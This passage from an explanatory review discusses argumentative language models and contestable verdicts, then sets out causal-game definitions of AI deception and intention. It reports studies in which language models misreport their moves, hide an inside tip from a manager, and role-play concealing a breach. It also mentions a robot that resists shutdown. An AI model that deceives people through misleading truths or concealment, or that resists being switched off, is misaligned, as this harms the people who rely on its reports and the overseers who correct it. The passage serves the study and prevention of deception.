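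The results strengthen the objection. On the same three datasets, accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points on average when GPT-4o mini rated the claim itself as well as the arguments. The best versions then scored 83.7% on TruthfulClaim, 80.4% on StrategyClaim and 73.3% on MedClaim, compared with 80.2%, 79.4% and 76.0% for GPT-4o mini alone. The arguments therefore added little on the first two datasets, and on the third the best version was less accurate than the model alone. Much of the accuracy came from the model's rating of the claim, which nothing in the graph explains. That rating can also be hard to overcome by argument. If the model rates a claim at 0.9, the attack has to exceed the support by more than 0.44 to change the verdict.

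A fixed calculation still has an advantage over letting a model decide which side won a debate. Ng and colleagues compared MArgE with debates in which two models argued and GPT-4o mini chose the verdict. With one pair of models, the debates' accuracy on TruthfulClaim ranged from 59% to 84%, depending on which model spoke first and which side each took. MArgE scored 82% with the same pair.

In some applications, the scores can come from measured data instead of a model's estimates. *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues, 2025), which Toni co-authored, uses this approach to look for bias in a classifier. The method takes one person and finds the most similar people in the data. Among them, it measures how often the classifier gives a favourable result to members of a protected group, such as women, and how often it does so for everyone else. If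 the rates are 50% and 70%, the argument that the group is at a disadvantage has a strength of 0.2 under DF-QuAD.

Other arguments can attack this conclusion on the grounds that the comparison group is too small, leaves out relevant people or contains too few members of one group. The method then combines the evidence from comparison groups of different sizes.

With groups of 50, 100 and 200 people, the method detected bias perfectly in three classifiers that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these classifiers rejected all black women. An earlier argumentation method missed that bias entirely because it considers race and sex separately.

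The researchers also had ChatGPT-4o make predictions from COMPAS, the dataset about criminal defendants. Among 1,000 sampled people, their method found 129 cases of bias against African Americans, while the earlier method found none. The true number is unknown, so the higher count alone does not show that their method detects bias better. Anyone who doubts a finding can recount the outcomes behind it, which is impossible with a language model's rating of 0.8. The method works only where there are outcomes to count, and its designers still have to decide what makes two people similar.

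### When the challenger is wrong

The calculation does not stop a user from turning a correct verdict into a wrong one. If the inspection did take place yesterday and a user lowers its score to 0.3 by mistake, the claim still falls to 0.35. The proof about challenges guarantees the direction of the change, whether or not the challenger is right. Strength change explanations could help a dishonest user find the smallest edit that gives the desired result. In ArgEval, a bad edit would affect every later patient to whom the argument applied.

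Requiring challengers to add arguments instead of editing scores would help, because other people could then attack a bad argument. But somebody has to score the new argument. If the challenger scores it, they can give it the maximum of 1 and win. If the language model scores it, the model is judging a complaint about its own output.

A second language model is not a reliable checker either. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) inserted structural faults, such as circular support, into argument graphs and asked a language model to find them. It found nearly all of them, but wrongly flagged almost one in ten correct graphs and sometimes gave different results for identical inputs. Bąba and Chudziak recommend starting with exact automatic checks and leaving people to decide what no other method can. Those automatic checks cannot settle questions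 like whether an inspection is out of date.

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026), a position paper Toni co-wrote, proposes that each argument link to the text it came from. Anyone could then look up a detail in the source, such as the date of an inspection.

Another safeguard is to separate challenging a decision from changing it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes information sufficient to start a review from information sufficient to overturn a decision. An argumentative language model doesn't make this distinction, because it recalculates its verdict immediately after any edit. A hospital or bank could treat an edit as a request for review and keep the original decision until someone had checked the evidence.

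The evidence needed to contest an answer often has to come from outside the system. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks challenges on four levels and argues that explanations, even combined with human intuition, support only the lowest two. At the highest level, a person shows that a decision violates the decision maker's own ethical principles. For example, a student accused of cheating might show that she did not cheat, which an explanation of how the software reached its accusation cannot establish. An argument graph would let her enter her evidence, but she would still have to find it.

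### Tests with people

The experiments from Toni's group do not show whether ordinary users would make good corrections. The papers on the original system, MArgE, bias detection and ArgEval all leave evaluation with people to future work. In the brain tumour case, the researchers made the corrections themselves and had access to the right answers.

*GroundWork* (2026) describes a system in which people and language models build and revise a shared argument structure from a collection of documents. Its study with experts found that similar structures could come from quite different reasoning and different divisions of labour between person and model. A finished structure may therefore not show whether an expert examined the model's arguments or simply accepted them.

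Vasileiou and colleagues say future tests should measure whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than doing the work without AI, whether people and AI systems together make fewer errors than either does alone, and how easily people can find the mistakes in a graph. They warn that people may rely on such systems too much unless they can tell which arguments rest on strong evidence and which are speculation.

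## Defining AI deception by belief and intention

An argumentative language model writes and scores the arguments that people inspect. If it picked true but one-sided arguments to get a particular verdict, a reader could check every argument in the graph and still form a false belief. Calling this deception requires a definition that fits machines and separates deception from ordinary mistakes. Toni proposed one with Francis Rhys Ward, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). The version below comes from two other papers that restate it.

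Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, give three conditions. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. S does not believe the proposition.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) gives almost the same definition, but describes T as accepting the proposition and S as not operating as though it were true. In both versions, belief and intention depend only on how an agent behaves and how it would behave in other circumstances, so neither version requires anyone to establish that a machine has a mind.

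### Belief in a causal game

The definition uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of what influences what when several agents interact. A game contains chance events, the agents' decisions, and utilities, which are numbers for how well each agent does. Arrows show how these affect one another, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes before choosing. An agent's policy is its rule for deciding based on what it observes.

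An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false. In this sense, a driver heading for a bridge believes it is open if she would turn back on seeing a barrier, but not if she would carry on regardless.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak opponent. S gains 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

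Suppose T attacks only if S retreats. The table below shows S's utility under each policy, with the last row showing its utility from honesty if T were certain not to attack.

| S's policy | When strong | When weak | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest (defend if strong, retreat if weak) | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with T certain not to attack | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

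S therefore does best by always defending. T can't improve on its policy either, because 90% of the opponents it sees defending are strong. The two policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its policy alone.

When a weak S defends, T holds back, just as it would if it had seen that S was strong. It would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. T therefore believes that S is strong, and this is false. S does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend whatever it observed about itself. (The last line of the example in the paper has "weak" here, where the definition needs "strong".)

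By the same test, S does not believe that it is weak either. The third condition therefore does not require S to know the truth. It is enough that S's behaviour does not depend on whether the proposition is true.

### Intention as the reason for a policy

The last condition to show is that S intentionally causes T's decision. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), which Toni co-wrote, defines intention by the reasons for a choice. An agent intends an outcome if some other policy would be at least as good for the agent were that outcome certain to happen anyway.

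In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew it would happen. Lawyers would call Bob's intent to get the money direct intent. The definition leaves out indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone intends.

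In the war game, S chooses a policy worth 2.9 over an honest one worth 2.8. If T were certain not to attack, the honest policy would be worth 3.0 and S would prefer it. S therefore defends in order to prevent an attack, which satisfies the first condition.

The full definition also requires the smallest set of outcomes and circumstances that makes the alternative as good. Ruling out an attack when S is weak is enough here, because T would not attack a strong S that was honest. S therefore intends to prevent an attack only when it is weak, which is also when T's belief is false.

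Under this requirement, an agent can have several reasons at once. Someone may give to charity to help people, to impress friends and to reduce a tax bill, when none of these reasons would have been enough alone. The donor intends all three outcomes, but not the charity newsletter that comes with the donation. An agent also intends the means to its ends. For example, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can finish fetching coffee intends to stay on. Research on corrigibility tries to prevent this kind of resistance.

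### Training agents not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways to stop S from learning a deceptive policy. One, path-specific objectives, removes the arrow from S's decision to T's during training. S then learns as though its move had no effect on T. It can gain only the reward of 1 from choosing the act that suits its type, so it learns to be honest.

The other method, shielding, starts from a policy known to be safe and checks any better-scoring policy before S may adopt it. The check tests the conditions for deception in every possible setting of the game. If a policy is deceptive in any setting, S keeps the best honest policy found so far.

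Shielding and path-specific objectives both produced the best honest policy in the war game, while an agent trained without them learned to deceive. The two methods gave different results in a second game. T bets on a number from 0 to 2 that only S can see, and S gains when T is right. But one time in ten, S would gain more if T bet on the next number up (or on 0 if the true number is 2). Without a safeguard, S learned to misreport on those occasions. Shielding again produced the best honest policy. Under path-specific objectives, S did not deceive, but it learned nothing useful, because influencing T was its only way to gain. This method would also stop an AI system from learning to teach or persuade anyone.

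These are proofs of concept in games that can be solved by hand. Each game has a single round, T's policy is fixed, and there are few enough settings to check them all. The shield also needs a causal graph and the proposition that S might deceive T about. For a real system, someone would have to supply both, and could easily overlook the proposition that mattered.

### Misleading truths, honest errors and old beliefs

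The definition does not require S to say anything false. Suppose a contractor wants a bridge to reopen. The contractor truthfully tells the manager that the last inspection found no cracks, but doesn't mention that there was a flood afterwards. The manager concludes that the bridge is sound and reopens it. If the bridge is not sound, and the contractor did not believe it was sound, the contractor has deceived the manager.

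Starace and colleagues count this as an advantage of the definition. They describe a language-model game character that steers players away from their goals. It used misdirection instead of fabrication in 95.8% of cases, so checking its statements for falsehoods would have missed nearly all of its deception. The players were also language models, so the result does not show how well the character would fool people.

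The definition excludes most honest errors. If the contractor believed that the bridge was sound, the third condition fails, and the report was mistaken persuasion. Invented facts are harder to classify. A language model might cite a source that does not exist, and might have cited it whether or not it existed. In that case the model has no behavioural belief that the source exists, but a reader who relies on it does. This counts as deception unless the condition about intention fails.

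The definition works less well when T already held the false belief. Suppose a buyer wrongly thinks a painting is an original because a catalogue lists it as one. The seller says it is probably a copy, but the buyer trusts the catalogue. The seller then offers a discount and the buyer accepts. The seller intentionally caused the purchase, the buyer's false belief affected it, and the seller does not share that belief. All three conditions hold, even though the seller tried to correct the mistake.

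This happens because the conditions require S to cause T's decision but not T's belief. The informal definition that Sahbane and colleagues take from philosophy does require causing the belief. One could repair the restated conditions by adding that T would not have held the belief if S had followed the alternative policy. The seller would then not count as deceiving the buyer, who would have believed the catalogue even without the discount. The war game would still count as deception, because an honest retreat would have shown T the truth.

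### Definitions without intention

Other researchers leave intention out because they doubt that it applies to AI systems. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang et al., 2025) defines a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the signaller's, acts reasonably on it, and in doing so benefits or could benefit the signaller. The receiver's belief need not be false. A system that tried to mislead someone but accidentally led them to the truth, because it was itself mistaken, could therefore count as deceptive under this definition, but not under the one by Toni and her co-authors.

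Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, leave intention out of their definition of deception because researchers have not settled whether it is a useful idea for language models. They borrow the definition from the study of animals. A bird that feigns injury misleads a predator and benefits from doing so, whether or not it intends to.

Judging deception by results alone is unreliable because chance can produce the same results. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips two coins. One decides whether it says it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it says it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it says it will trade and will not admit it. This looks deceitful, but nothing in the system selected the statement for its effect on anyone.

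Something similar can happen in real language models, which usually choose each word partly at random from a list of likely ones. Shkolnikov asked two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, about records they had just been shown. Where random selection could produce a false answer, about one in five answers was false. Some were false even though the true answer had a higher probability in the model.

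A definition that requires intention excludes the coin-flipping system, because its coins would fall the same way even if the user were certain to be fooled. Chen and colleagues can exclude it too. They distinguish deception from error by looking for false signals that become more likely as they become more useful, recur in similar situations and change what the receiver does. But these criteria bring back much of what they set aside, since they also depend on whether a system produces a signal because of what the signal achieves.

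### Inferring intention from behaviour

Ward and colleagues argue that observers can test whether a system has an intention without looking inside it. The observers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes its policy. If it does, it was acting at least partly to bring about that outcome.

They apply this to two agents trained on a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, one agent had always found the coin at the far end. When researchers put a coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. The other agent had trained with coins in many places and changed course to reach the coin, so it had intended to get it.

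The paper also reports a few demonstrations with GPT-4, then a leading language model. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to make the user seek help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

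Later experiments apply much the same test to deception, even when the researchers avoid the word "intention". Taylor and Bergen had 18 language models play simple games for points, in which a model chose a move and sent the other player a message about it. In a competitive game, 11 of the models misreported their move significantly more often when the message could still affect the other player's choice than when the other player had already chosen. This suggests that those models misreported partly to influence the other player. Taylor and Bergen say that their results do not show whether language models deceive intentionally.

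Shkolnikov had Gemma and Qwen play a trading system that had used an inside tip and now had to report to its manager, and varied whether the manager already knew about the tip. When the manager did not know, the preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. The models were therefore responding to whether concealment could work. But the size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was phrased. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive wording, and only 8 points and 1 point with negative wording.

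Shkolnikov also asked where this behaviour comes from. Telling the models to hide the source of the tip raised concealment far more than giving them only a motive did, by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Even without that instruction, the models may have learned the strategy from their training data. Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment has yet shown a model with a deceptive objective of its own. Whose objective it is matters for deciding who is responsible, but it does not settle whether the model deceived anyone. A spy who lies on orders is still lying, and neither Shkolnikov's definition of deceit nor the one Toni co-wrote requires the objective to be the deceiver's own.

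### Where the behavioural test breaks down

The test is reliable only if the system adapts well to changes in its situation. Ward and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, intention inferred from behaviour matches intention defined by the agent's own beliefs and utilities. The agent must choose the best policy after every possible change to its environment, and it must abandon the alternative policy only when it gains from the switch. They argue that GPT-4 came close enough to meeting them for the result to apply approximately, but admit that it is unclear how far language models meet these assumptions.

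Departures from them can cause errors in both directions. A model that kept lying out of habit after the lie stopped being useful would seem not to have lied intentionally. A model whose answers change with small differences in wording could seem to have intentions it lacks. A model might also recognise the test and act in a way that passes it.

Observers must also understand the situation as the agent does. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. The test cannot distinguish between several possible explanations, because changing the prompt can alter what a model believes or wants as well as guaranteeing an outcome. On a naive reading, GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. It may instead have failed to recognise what the instructions were for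 until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the new wording shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think this problem is widespread. People infer what an animal believes from its behaviour by relying on a fair idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and both can change with the prompt. When a prompt told Google's Gemini models that they were Qwen, a different model, they usually kept saying so when questioned. Smith and colleagues think the prompt changed what the models believed. If so, the models' answers were false but not deceptive.

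Other prompts seem to produce role-play. Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to act as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president, described its own rigid posture and rush of adrenaline between lines of dialogue. It may have been writing fiction with no intention of fooling anyone. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Lessons from a Chimp* about actors, whose willingness to betray friends on stage is little guide to how they behave elsewhere. They ask researchers to use control conditions and to avoid words like "pretending" unless the evidence supports them. The behavioural definition at least gives "intends" a meaning that researchers can test by experiment.

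Even a correct result may not identify the kind of deception that worries safety researchers most. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner thinks. It still meets all three conditions, because it whines in order to get the door opened, the owner wrongly believes that it needs the toilet, and the dog does not act as though it needed the toilet. The definition therefore covers learned habits as well as deliberate attempts to change what somebody believes. One could separate the two by checking whether the dog stops whining when its owner is plainly sceptical.

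For language models, Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying agents that act as well as talk. When a model contradicts itself in conversation, observers can't tell which statement it believes. An agent that edits files or makes trades may act against what it says, which is better evidence of what it believes. Smith and colleagues warn, though, that such behaviour can have many other explanations.
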